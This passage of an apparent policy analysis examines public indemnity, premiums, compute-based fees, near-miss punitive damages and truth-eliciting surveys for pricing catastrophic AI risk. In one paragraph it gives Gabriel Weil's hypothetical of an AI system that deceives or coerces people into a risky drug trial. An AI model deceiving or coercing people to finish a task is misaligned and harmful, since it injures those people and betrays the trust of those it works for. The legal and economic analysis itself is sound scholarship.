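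Any attempt to measure an implicit guarantee for AI developers would run into that problem, and nobody appears to have published an estimate. Even a lender that expected no rescue and stood to lose everything in a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe would add only a tenth of a percentage point to its interest rate. The banks' experience shows how hard it is to take back a guarantee. Investors still thought a rescue very likely after Congress had given regulators the legal means to refuse one.

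### What Washington has said about AI

American officials have refused to promise AI developers a rescue, but most of the public argument has been about a financing crash. In that case, a developer earns too little to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and its lenders, suppliers and shareholders lose money. If a developer's model instead caused a catastrophe, the outsiders it harmed might have a legal claim against the developer. An indemnity would pay those claims but would not repay the developer's loans.

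The argument intensified on November 5, 2025, after remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. When an interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", Friar replied "Exactly", according to Common Dreams, but she took the remark back within hours. OpenAI had to finance $1.4 trillion of data-center and infrastructure commitments, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman rules out government bailout for OpenAI amid financing debate* (2025). Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on November 6 that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. A day later, unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

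Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suggested in a November 18 letter to the White House that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy "so the government has no choice but to step in" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She pointed out that the company had asked the administration for tax credits and for loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act. This evidence is thin, since plenty of companies ask for subsidies without any such plan. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks because failure is normal in the technology industry.

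Altman's own words are better evidence that developers expect help. Gizmodo reported that, on a podcast released that week, he said that given AI's likely economic impact, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". He cited earlier financial crises as precedents, but the remark applies to a catastrophe as well as a financial crash. It shows that the head of a frontier developer expects the government to step in, which is the belief charity hazard requires. It doesn't show whether OpenAI takes less care as a result.

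A year later, the fight over financing had spread across the political spectrum. From the left, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, attacked a bipartisan bill as a giveaway to the sector. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, objected from the right and compared the data-center boom to the bank bailouts of 2008. Such opposition makes it harder to bail out a developer that can't repay its lenders, but it would probably matter much less if voters had lost their electricity or their savings.

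Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI catastrophe in a CNBC interview on September 21, 2026, soon after an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade as high as 10 percent. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused the labs of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield", which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Unlike an indemnity, which would pay victims' claims, a shield would cancel them. But Bessent also refused to let the government take over the labs' responsibility, which seems to rule out an indemnity too, at least a free one.

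By October, the administration was presenting legal liability as its alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this, and that courts have yet to settle how to divide blame between a model's developer and its user.

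Even a clear liability rule would leave $450 billion of the hypothetical loss unpaid. Bessent and the task force have said who should be responsible, but not who pays once the responsible company is bankrupt. Their refusals are also weak evidence of what a government would do after a catastrophe, because if Trout is right, officials will pay then even after refusing beforehand, when refusing has no consequences for them.

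### Would a written promise replace the unwritten one?

The United States has had federal deposit insurance since the 1930s, but large banks still gained an advantage from being too big to fail, through debts that the insurance did not cover. An AI indemnity would leave similar gaps. The developer's lenders could still hope for a separate rescue, and if the indemnity had a dollar limit, victims would expect help with losses above it.

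A written promise would also make a possible rescue certain. Before 2008, governments practised what the IMF calls "constructive ambiguity", leaving it unclear whether they would save a large bank. Investors still accepted lower interest from those banks, so the ambiguity did not remove the implicit guarantee, but some doubt about a rescue gives lenders some reason to be careful. If developers now put the chance of a rescue at 50 percent, half of the protection an indemnity gives them would replace what they already expect, and the rest would be new.

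However, a government can set terms in advance that it could not obtain in an emergency, when victims need money at once and the developer may have none left. Trout argues that the explicit federal backstops for terrorism and nuclear power got private companies to buy more insurance than they would have otherwise, which reduced the public's share of any loss. He also notes that Congress later phased out the nuclear indemnity in favour of pooling among the operators because it was worried about charity hazard.

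Indemnification would therefore probably replace only part of the government's implicit guarantee. It would work best for victims' claims, where the government is most likely to pay anyway and the written promise covers the same loss. A developer could pay its premium every year and still assume that the government would not let it default on its data center debt, so the premium would give it a reason to prevent harm to outsiders but not to borrow less.

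## Can a premium make a developer take more care?

Economists since Arthur Pigou, in the early twentieth century, have argued that a factory should pay a tax equal to the harm its smoke does. Even an owner who doesn't care about the neighbours will then clean up the smoke if that costs less than the tax. Trout applies the same reasoning to a premium equal to the expected loss. The argument works only if the premium falls when the developer takes more care, and the fee he recommends may not fall.

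### The theory

Suppose a developer spends *c* dollars a year on care, which could mean security, testing or slower releases. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability of a catastrophe that year, which falls as *c* rises, and let *L* be the loss. The yearly cost to society is the spending plus the expected loss:

*c* + *p*(*c*)*L*

The best level of care minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected loss. Past that point, another dollar spent on care prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

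A developer with assets *A* can't lose more than *A*. Without insurance, it therefore minimizes a different sum:

*c* + *p*(*c*)*A*

If *L* is ten times *A*, the developer stops spending when one more dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected loss to society.

If the state pays the whole loss and charges a premium of *p*(*c*)*L*, the developer's yearly cost becomes *c* + *p*(*c*)*L*, the same as society's. A developer motivated only by money then chooses the level of care that is best for society. It can afford the premium because the premium depends on the expected harm. Shavell (2010) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that a company can often pay a tax on expected harm in full even when it could never pay for the harm itself.

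The developer in the earlier example is worth $50 billion and could cause a $500 billion catastrophe. To keep the numbers simple, the yearly probability is raised here to 1 percent, and spending $1 billion a year on care would cut it to 0.6 percent. Society's expected yearly loss would fall by $2 billion, from $5 billion to $3 billion, which is twice what the care costs. The uninsured developer's own expected loss would fall by only $200 million, from $500 million to $300 million, so it would not spend the $1 billion.

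Yearly costs, in billions of dollars:

| Who decides | Without the extra care | With the extra care | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 5.0 | 4.0 | Spend |
| Uninsured developer | 0.5 | 1.3 | Decline |
| Indemnified developer, flat premium | 5.0 | 6.0 | Decline |
| Indemnified developer, premium reflects 40% of the reduction | 5.0 | 5.2 | Decline |
| Indemnified developer, premium reflects all of the reduction | 5.0 | 4.0 | Spend |

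A fully indemnified developer will spend $1 billion on safety only if doing so cuts its premium by more than $1 billion, so the premium must reflect more than half of the reduction in risk. Making the developer bear the first $10 billion of losses lowers that share only to 49 percent.

The flat premium in the table is actuarially fair for a careless developer, but it gives the developer no reason to take more care. In this respect it is worse than no insurance. If the same reduction in risk cost only $100 million, an uninsured developer would pay for it to protect its own $50 billion, but a developer with a flat premium would not.

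The premium need not be exactly right. If the government charged $1 billion too much whatever the developer did, the developer would have just as much reason to be careful, though it might give up on frontier models. Underestimating the risk weakens the incentive more. If officials estimated every probability at half its true value, the premium would fall from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion and the developer would only break even by taking care.

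Being close to bankruptcy can also encourage a company to take care, which benefits society. Trout's 2025 article cites an argument by the economist Randolph Beard that such a company gets a discount on care, because it would otherwise lose the money to its victims if it caused an accident. For rare catastrophes the discount is tiny. In the example, there is a 0.6 percent chance that the developer would have lost the $1 billion anyway, so the discount is worth $6 million.

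### What happened when Michigan stopped charging everyone the same

The best direct evidence comes from gas stations. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) describes how Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded with public funds that paid for leaks on the owners' behalf. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new and double-walled or made of old bare steel. Fuel taxes supplied most of the money.

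By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. As of 2004, one large insurer's base prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Better leak detection earned a 10 percent discount, and a past leak added 10 to 20 percent.

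The share of Michigan's facilities with leaks then fell by more than 20 percent relative to the neighbouring states. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They attribute the improvement to owners closing or replacing leak-prone tanks before an accident. Careful owners choosing private insurance does not explain the result, because nearly every owner used a public fund where one existed.

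But when Michigan's prices began to vary with risk, owners also began to pay roughly what their cover cost instead of a small fraction of it. The higher average price could have led some owners to close old tanks even if every owner had paid the same. The insurers also had an easier job than a government would have with AI, because they could look up a tank's age and material and had thousands of leaks a year to learn from.

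Gas stations also resemble AI developers in being small relative to the harm they can cause. Many are small businesses, and a large leak can cost more than the station will ever earn. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines after a leak give such owners too little reason to take care, because they can declare bankruptcy, whereas insurance can lead them to take the right amount of care.

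### Charging by compute

Trout's recommended fee depends on effective compute, much as the nuclear fees he criticises depended on reactor output. A developer acting alone could probably lower its fee only by training a smaller model.

Shavell's paper shows what such a charge does. He separates how much of a dangerous activity a company undertakes, *x*, from the precautions it takes on each unit, *e*. If the company's benefit is *b*(*x*) and the state taxes each unit at a rate *t*, the company maximizes

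*b*(*x*) − (*t* + *e*)*x*

Precautions here cost the company money and save it none, so it takes no precautions, though it does cut back on the activity. In Shavell's example of oil tankers, a well-chosen tax leads to the right number of voyages for ships that take no precautions against spills.

For AI, that would mean fewer or smaller training runs with no extra security or testing. Under the hypothetical fee schedule described earlier, a developer would pay $1.05 billion less for a training run just above the threshold than for one ten times larger. Spending $1 billion to protect the larger model from theft would not reduce the fee.

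Discouraging large training runs still has some value if danger rises with compute. But a developer might respond by improving its model in ways that don't raise the fee, such as giving it more compute when it answers questions. The fee also applies once per training run, so it wouldn't rise if the developer later released the model for anyone to download and modify.

The survey could reward care indirectly, since experts who see developers becoming more careful will lower their estimates, but a careful developer would share that reward with its competitors. Trout's sample question asks about "an AI trained on compute x", which covers every developer with a model of that size. Suppose five equally large developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing the catrastrophe, and each pays a fee based on the average. If one of them spends the $1 billion, its own risk falls to 0.6 percent and the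 average falls to 0.92 percent. Its fee drops by $400 million, leaving it $600 million worse off, while its four competitors save $400 million each without spending anything. If all five spent the money, each fee would fall by $2 billion, but none has a reason to go first. With only two developers, the first to spend the money would break even.

The individual fee that Trout briefly mentions would avoid this problem if the experts could tell the developers apart. Others have proposed charges that depend directly on a developer's practices. Weil argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that insurers could base premiums on a model's compute, its results on capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys it. A new training run or a decision to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would trigger a new assessment.

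*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers pay investors in catastrophe bonds a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent index of each developer's safety. Such an index could reward security and testing as well as smaller models. But it would have to change the surcharge by a large amount to make a developer take more care. In the running example, cutting a safer developer's surcharge by $300 million would cover less than a third of the cost of becoming safer.

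Shavell also asks how a state should combine a tax with liability. Under liability, nobody needs to estimate the risk in advance, because a court only has to measure the harm after it happens. But in his model, liability misses some of the harm because some victims never sue. The best policy there is to hold companies liable for all the harm they can be made to pay for, and to add a tax equal to the expected harm that liability misses. He leaves bankruptcy out of the model, but the same logic suggests keeping the developer's $50 billion at risk and taxing it for the expected harm from the other $450 billion. That tax would be $4.5 billion a year if the developer took no extra care.

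An indemnity, by contrast, removes most of the developer's liability and relies on the premium to encourage care. Liability rewards every kind of care, whether or not officials can see it. If the premium depended only on compute, the developer in the example could be left with less reason to take care than it had without the scheme. The state could avoid this by taxing the developer and compensating victims directly, without promising to pay what the developer owes them.

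### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil doubts that a tax can work well for AI. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he contrasted AI with climate change, where he once campaigned for a carbon tax. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so governments know what to tax, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He wants a "misalignment tax" that falls on systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and he thinks courts can better identify those systems after they have done some harm.

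Weil's original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's compensation. His standard example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become ill. The developer can pay for those injuries. But the developer could not have been confident beforehand that a system willing to deceive people would do nothing worse, so the court would also charge it punitive damages for risking a catastrophe.

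Weil gives a formula for each victim's punitive award, *S*, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay for. *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total payable harm one would have expected from the system. The last fraction compares how much preventing this injury would reduce the catastrophic risk with how much preventing other payable harms would reduce it. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

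In the running example, *N* is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm, so that *C*ₜ is $50 million, and that all the injuries are equally related to the catastrophe. If the near miss happens, the victims together receive punitive damages of $5 billion × 100/50, or $10 billion. The developer has a 50 percent chance of paying this, so its expected payment is $5 billion, which equals the expected harm *N*.

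If the chance of a near miss is only 10 percent, the award has to be $50 billion, which is everything the developer has. If near misses are any rarer, the developer can't pay the full award and the original problem returns. Near misses must therefore be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe for the awards to work, because the catastrophe's harm is ten times what the developer is worth. Weil also suggests that juries could in practice estimate *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done. The developer could then afford the awards, but they would be too small. It would owe $5 billion after a near miss, and with a 10 percent chance of one it would expect to pay only $500 million.

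Weil's articles and interviews address most of Trout's objections to the plan. On due process, he agrees that courts are unlikely to allow punitive damages based on harm that never happened. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that American law has no precedent for such awards and reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. A statute could remove the malice or recklessness requirement and might ease the due process concern by giving developers fair warning.

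Near misses may be rare, but Weil answers that developers only have to expect them. If the threat works, developers will be so careful that no case arises. He admits that some dangers may give no warning and that his plan would do little about those. He also worries that developers might eliminate small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely, so his formula gives more weight to injuries that share a cause with the larger danger. The threat could also tempt developers to hide near misses, which would deprive everyone else of the best available evidence about the risk.

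Erratic juries can weaken deterrence even when their awards are correct on average, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Weil thinks juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, since developers respond to the average award they expect, but that would be right only if developers could pay any award. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, a jury is equally likely to choose $10 billion or $70 billion, and the developer can pay at most $50 billion. The developer then expects to pay only $30 billion.

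A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that lists ways AI could kill everyone and raises damages for each one a case matches. Weil considers Hanson's formula arbitrary, but he would accept a better one if a legislature wrote it into law.

Weil has no full answer to Trout's worry that developers would spend on lawyers instead of safety. He expects each side to bring experts who disagree about how bad the accident could have been, which gives a rich defendant a lot to contest. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that a cautious insurer has a say even when a developer's managers dismiss the danger. Developers could dispute a premium too, by challenging the government's estimates in court or lobbying to lower them, but they would still have to pay something before anyone was hurt.

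Weil has since conceded that private insurance can do only part of the job of making developers take more care. In his July 2026 article he writes that extreme risks will hardly affect a private premium, since the insurer would go bankrupt along with the developer. He therefore wants private insurance for the harms that insurers can pay for, and suggests near-miss damages, shared liability among developers and a public backstop for the rest. A public premium could work alongside near-miss damages only if the indemnity excluded punitive damages, because otherwise the treasury would pay the penalty meant to make the developer careful.

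### Charging for extinction

A premium for the risk of human extinction would be purely a tax, since nobody would be left to make a claim. It could still encourage care, because a developer would want to reduce the premium even if it got no cover in return.

Choosing the amount is difficult because Pigou's principle, that a government should charge for the harm, doesn't specify whose lives to include. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all would be $80 billion, more than the developer in the example is worth. If the United States counted only its own residents, the charge would be about $3.4 billion. Counting future generations would make the charge far larger.

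Near-miss damages have the same problem. Weil says that a developer whose system carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction should owe a millionth of the value of humanity, which at the regulators' rate is the same $80 billion. He argues that if the developer also had a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion, the gamble would be good for the company but bad for the world. This is true if the company's profit is the only benefit, because its expected profit of $50 billion is smaller than the expected harm. But customers also gain from AI, and patients might gain a great deal from the medicines it finds. If those benefits were worth more than $30 billion, a tax on the harm alone would stop a project whose expected benefits exceeded its expected harm.

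A libertarian version of the tax, known as apocalypse insurance, would send the money to the people whose lives are at risk. On this view, endangering others without being able to compensate them is a kind of theft. Nobody can collect after extinction, so the developer would have to pay beforehand. For a one-in-a-million risk, a payment of $80 billion would give everyone on Earth $10.

This is hardly insurance, since it pays out before any loss and spreads no risk. It also depends on a probability of extinction that can't be estimated from past cases. Some libertarians reject it on principle, because it punishes people for harm they have not done and gives officials wide discretion over what counts as dangerous. A developer might also offer people a share of its future wealth instead of cash, which would cost it little today and so do little to change its behavior.

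A deeper problem is that the payment people require to accept a risk of death can rise faster than the risk. Someone who accepts $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death may refuse $1 million for a one-in-ten chance, although both offers equal $10 million per expected death, and some people would refuse any sum. If the developer needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would stop it. A government can impose a tax without unanimous consent, but the arrangement is then no longer the voluntary trade that made the idea attractive to libertarians.

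The tax is most useful when the risk is small. The Anthropic researcher cited earlier put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade as high as 10 percent. If one developer accounted for a hundredth of that risk, its tax would be $80 trillion. No company could pay that, so the tax would amount to a ban. A government that believed the estimate could forbid the training run directly.

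## Can developers be induced to report their risk estimates honestly?

A premium rewards care only if whoever sets it can tell careful developers from careless ones, and developers know more about how careful they are than any outsider does. Trout designed his survey to draw out what they know. One advantage over inspections is that a developer could report a 2 percent chance of catastrophe without revealing the security hole behind the estimate. But a higher estimate also means a higher fee, and nobody can check the answer, so the survey has to give developers some other reason to answer honestly.

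### Why ordinary scoring rules fail

Forecasting contests reward honesty with a scoring rule, which pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment rises with the logarithm of that probability, so forecasters maximize their expected payment by stating what they believe. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways to get honest answers to questions that can't be checked, but prefers such scoring rules whenever the truth will come out.

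Paying developers for accurate risk estimates once the outcome is known mostly won't work for catastrophes. A year without one doesn't reveal whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and a severe enough catastrophe may leave no one to make or receive the payment. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks a forecaster for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter and pays for the answer when the quarter ends. The forecaster should answer zero, because the firm will pay only if it survives.

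Scaling up the scoring payments doesn't help. Suppose the developer in the earlier example knows that the yearly risk of the $500 billion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, so its fair premium is $490 million, but its own report sets the premium. Reporting 1 in 10,000 would save it $441 million. To outweigh that saving, the logarithmic rule would have to charge it about $720 billion more after a catastrophe than if it had reported honestly. The developer is worth $50 billion, so it couldn't pay. In every year without a catastrophe, the developer would also collect about $280 million more in scoring payments by underreporting than by reporting honestly.

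### Checking answers against other answers

If no outcome is available, an organiser can compare respondents' answers with each other. Simply paying them to agree would lead anyone with unusual information to hide it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with a method they called peer prediction. They had product reviews in mind, but their numerical example works equally well for safety tests.

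Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model passes an expert's test 85 percent of the time and a dangerous one 45 percent of the time. An expert who saw the model fail still puts the chance that it passed a colleague's test at 54 percent, so an expert paid for agreement would report a pass. Under peer prediction, the organiser instead converts each report into a forecast of the colleague's report. "Fail" becomes a 54 percent forecast that the colleague will report a pass, and "pass" becomes a 71 percent forecast. The organiser then uses the logarithmic rule to score the forecast against the colleague's actual report. The expert who saw a failure expects a higher score for reporting it (−0.69) than for reporting a pass (−0.75), and the organiser can add a constant to the scores so that nobody has to pay to take part.

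The organiser must know all the probabilities in advance. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) describes this as a cold-start problem, because the probabilities come from past reports. An agency that wants to price AI catastrophes can't estimate them the way a website with millions of restaurant reviews can.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec, of MIT, removed that requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), the rule that Trout chose. Respondents pick an answer from a list and also predict what share of respondents will pick each answer. A respondent who picks answer *k* gets

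ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + *α* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x* is the share of respondents who chose an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it, and *p* is this respondent's prediction. The first term, the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term, summed over every answer *j* on the list, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The organiser chooses its weight, *α*.

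Suppose respondents are asked whether the chance of a catastrophe is above 1 percent. Everyone predicts that 20 percent will answer "above", but 30 percent do. Answering "above" scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and answering "below" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. Everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction if *α*, the weight on prediction accuracy, is 1. With that weight, the group's scores sum to zero, so paying respondents by score only moves money between them.

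The rule favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, illustrate this with taxpayers who exaggerate their deductions. These taxpayers tend to give higher estimates of how common exaggeration is than honest taxpayers do. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate it, and so expect the answer "yes, I exaggerate" to prove surprisingly common. Honest taxpayers reason the same way about "no".

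A small model shows the size of the incentive. Respondents start out thinking it equally likely that 40 percent or 10 percent of them privately believe the risk is above 1 percent. Those who hold that belief then predict a share of 34 percent, and the rest predict 22 percent. If everyone else is honest, the expected information scores are:

| Respondent's real belief | Answers "above" | Answers "below" |
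|---|---|---|
| Above 1 percent | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Below 1 percent | −0.33 | 0.02 |

The first group loses about 0.30 points by lying, and the second loses about 0.35. Honesty is therefore a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by answering differently as long as the others stay honest.

### What the proof assumes

Prelec's proof requires respondents to share a common prior, meaning that they would all make the same predictions if they had no private information, and to update it as perfect statisticians would. Two people with the same opinion must then make identical predictions, which Weaver and Prelec concede doesn't happen in practice. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes a rival rule, states that there is no known setting where this requirement is reasonable. AI risk seems an especially bad fit, since experts who have read the same papers still disagree enormously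 about it.

BTS also needs enough respondents that no single answer shifts the totals, though in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, honest answers kept their advantage in samples as small as ten. Because BTS requires a fixed list of answers, an agency would have to sort probabilities into brackets, and any bracket that few respondents choose requires a large sample. Lehmann describes a BTS survey of energy experts, by Zhou and colleagues (2019), that produced strange scores. Experts scored well if they forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11 to 25 percent or by 51 percent or more, but lost points if they forecast a rise of 26 to 50 percent.

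Finally, these methods require that respondents not care how their answers are used. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that research on the methods had until then considered only people with no stake in the result computed from their reports. A developer whose fee depends on that result has a strong financial stake in it.

### Later variants

Several researchers have relaxed the requirement for a large group. Lehmann writes that Witkowski and Parkes published a version in 2012 that works with three respondents and yes-or-no questions, and that Radanovic and Faltings extended it a year later to questions with more than two possible answers. *Collective Revelation* presents a mechanism that also adjusts for some experts knowing more than others.

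If all respondents answer "below" and predict that everyone will, they all score ln(1), which is zero. With *α* at 1, that is also the average score when everyone is honest, so agreeing on a false answer doesn't lower the group's average score. Newer rules make honesty the highest-scoring equilibrium by asking each respondent many questions and giving no reward for complete agreement. One family of rules needs more than twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so a survey with ten probability brackets would need more than 20 questions. These rules still can't detect when everyone reports the opposite of the truth. They also account only for the scores, and not for the lower fee that developers would gain by agreeing to answer "below".

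Choice-matching links an uncheckable question to a checkable one. An agency might ask whether the risk of catastrophe is above 1 percent and also whether any developer will report a serious security breach within a year. Each respondent's reward depends partly on how well the people who gave the same answer about catastrophe predicted the breach. This works only if respondents think the answers to the two questions are related, and finding such a pair is hard. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) tried it in Warsaw with questions about support for solar panels and for reforestation. Lehmann reports that only 54 percent of participants thought support for one rose with support for the other, and 25 percent thought that one fell as the other rose. Questions about AI security breaches have another problem, because developers have some control over whether anyone hears of a breach.

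### What the experiments found

Trout cites Weaver and Prelec as evidence that BTS works, but calls for more tests. In their first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. 24 of the items did not exist, so any claim to recognise one was false. Some participants were told that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would receive $25. The others had a one-in-three chance of winning $25 in a lottery. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. In a second experiment, 117 students took part online, earned 25 cents per claimed item and saw their earnings after each answer.

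Share of invented items that participants claimed to recognise:

| Incentive | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% |
| Payment for claiming items | 42% | 55% |
| BTS | 14% | 13% |
| BTS and payment for claiming items | 14% | 16% |

The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) removed nearly all the effect of the bribe, but the bribe was small. Claiming every item in the first experiment would have earned an extra $4.17, while the BTS reward, a one-in-three chance of $25, was worth $8.33 on average. Weaver and Prelec chose the amounts so that honesty would earn more. In another of their experiments, 76 percent of people asked a hypothetical question said they would vote to give $4 to an arts agency, but only 44 percent did so when the money was real. When BTS was applied to the hypothetical question, 47 percent said they would.

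Lehmann has a serious objection to most of this evidence. Participants were usually told that honest answers would earn them more, but not how the formula worked, so the experiments tested whether people believe such a promise. He calls this the intimidation method. It often works, but it would be a poor way to get honest reports from an AI company with its own economists. Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment without the promise, in which 27 people saw only what each answer had earned. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. But the payments came from scores in an earlier experiment, and nobody had to predict other people's answers, so it was not a full test of the rule.

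*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) used Bayesian truth serum (BTS) in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices, which they had reason to hide. Respondents in the BTS group could earn donations to charity, and this incentive increased admissions, especially of the practices that respondents found hardest to defend. This is the closest experiment to a developer admitting risk, but nobody knows how many of the psychologists were truthful. The survey was also anonymous, and respondents faced no penalty for an admission. Lehmann adds that the survey asked respondents how many offenders would deny their conduct, even though BTS rewards honesty only if everyone expects others to be honest.

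Other results are weaker. Barrage and Lee (2010) also asked about donations, and 81 percent of students supported a hypothetical donation while 40 percent supported a real one. The promise that honesty would pay reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent. It worked on women and inexperienced respondents and had no effect on the rest. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the promise made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language skills.

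Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers repeatedly play a simple peer-prediction game in which they could see the possible earnings. The players soon settled on false answers that paid better, while a control group paid a flat amount was more truthful. The game favoured flat pay because answering honestly took no effort and coordinating was easy. But a yearly survey of the same few companies would also give respondents practice with the payment scheme.

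The most encouraging studies concern forecasting. Karger and colleagues (2021) told one group of online participants that they would earn most by matching the predictions of proven forecasters. This group's forecasts were about as accurate as those of people scored against real outcomes, and better than those of people with no incentive. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for low-probability events when they scored people against a combination of others' forecasts. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained the payments to participants in full. People worked harder for information when their reward depended on others' answers than when it was fixed, but hardest when they bet on the truth. None of the forecasters in these studies stood to gain from a low forecast. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of these methods for policy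 yet.

### Would it work on AI developers?

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, five answer for the five leading developers, one for each. To set each developer's fee, the agency counts "above 1 percent" as a risk of 2 percent and "below" as 0.5 percent, averages the answers, and multiplies the average by a loss of $500 billion. A developer that switches its answer from "above" to "below" lowers the average by 0.015 percentage points and its own fee by $75 million.

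Trout's simplest remedy is to pay more for the scores. Miller and colleagues proved that this can work in their version, because multiplying every payment by the same number leaves honesty optimal and can outweigh any fixed gain from lying. In the model above, lying loses the developer 0.30 points, so the agency would have to pay just over $250 million per point. A company worth $50 billion could absorb stakes of that size, even though an honest "above" would have a one-in-five chance of losing it about $210 million. The agency would have to pay more per point if a developer planned several training runs, since one low answer would cut the fee for each of them. A developer might also lie because an "above" answer on file could help a plaintiff show that it knew of the danger, and Weaver and Prelec point out that it is hard to keep respondents anonymous while paying them.

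A more serious problem is that larger payouts can encourage concealment. BTS rewards information that helps predict what others will say, and a developer's most valuable information may not help with that. Suppose its engineers find a dangerous flaw that no outsider could have noticed. The developer now believes the risk is above 1 percent, but it has learned nothing about how the outside experts will answer. It still thinks it equally likely that 40 percent or 10 percent of them hold the "above" view, so it expects to score −0.20 points for telling the truth and −0.02 for answering "below". The developer therefore does better under the scoring rule by concealing the flaw, and a larger payout increases the gain from doing so.

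*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, describes a grading scheme with a similar problem. The scheme scored graders against a figure independent of anything they had seen, so it could not reward them for honest grades. A developer's secrets would rarely be completely unrelated to what outsiders know, because experts can test released models and engineers change jobs. But the better a developer keeps a secret, the less BTS pays for revealing it.

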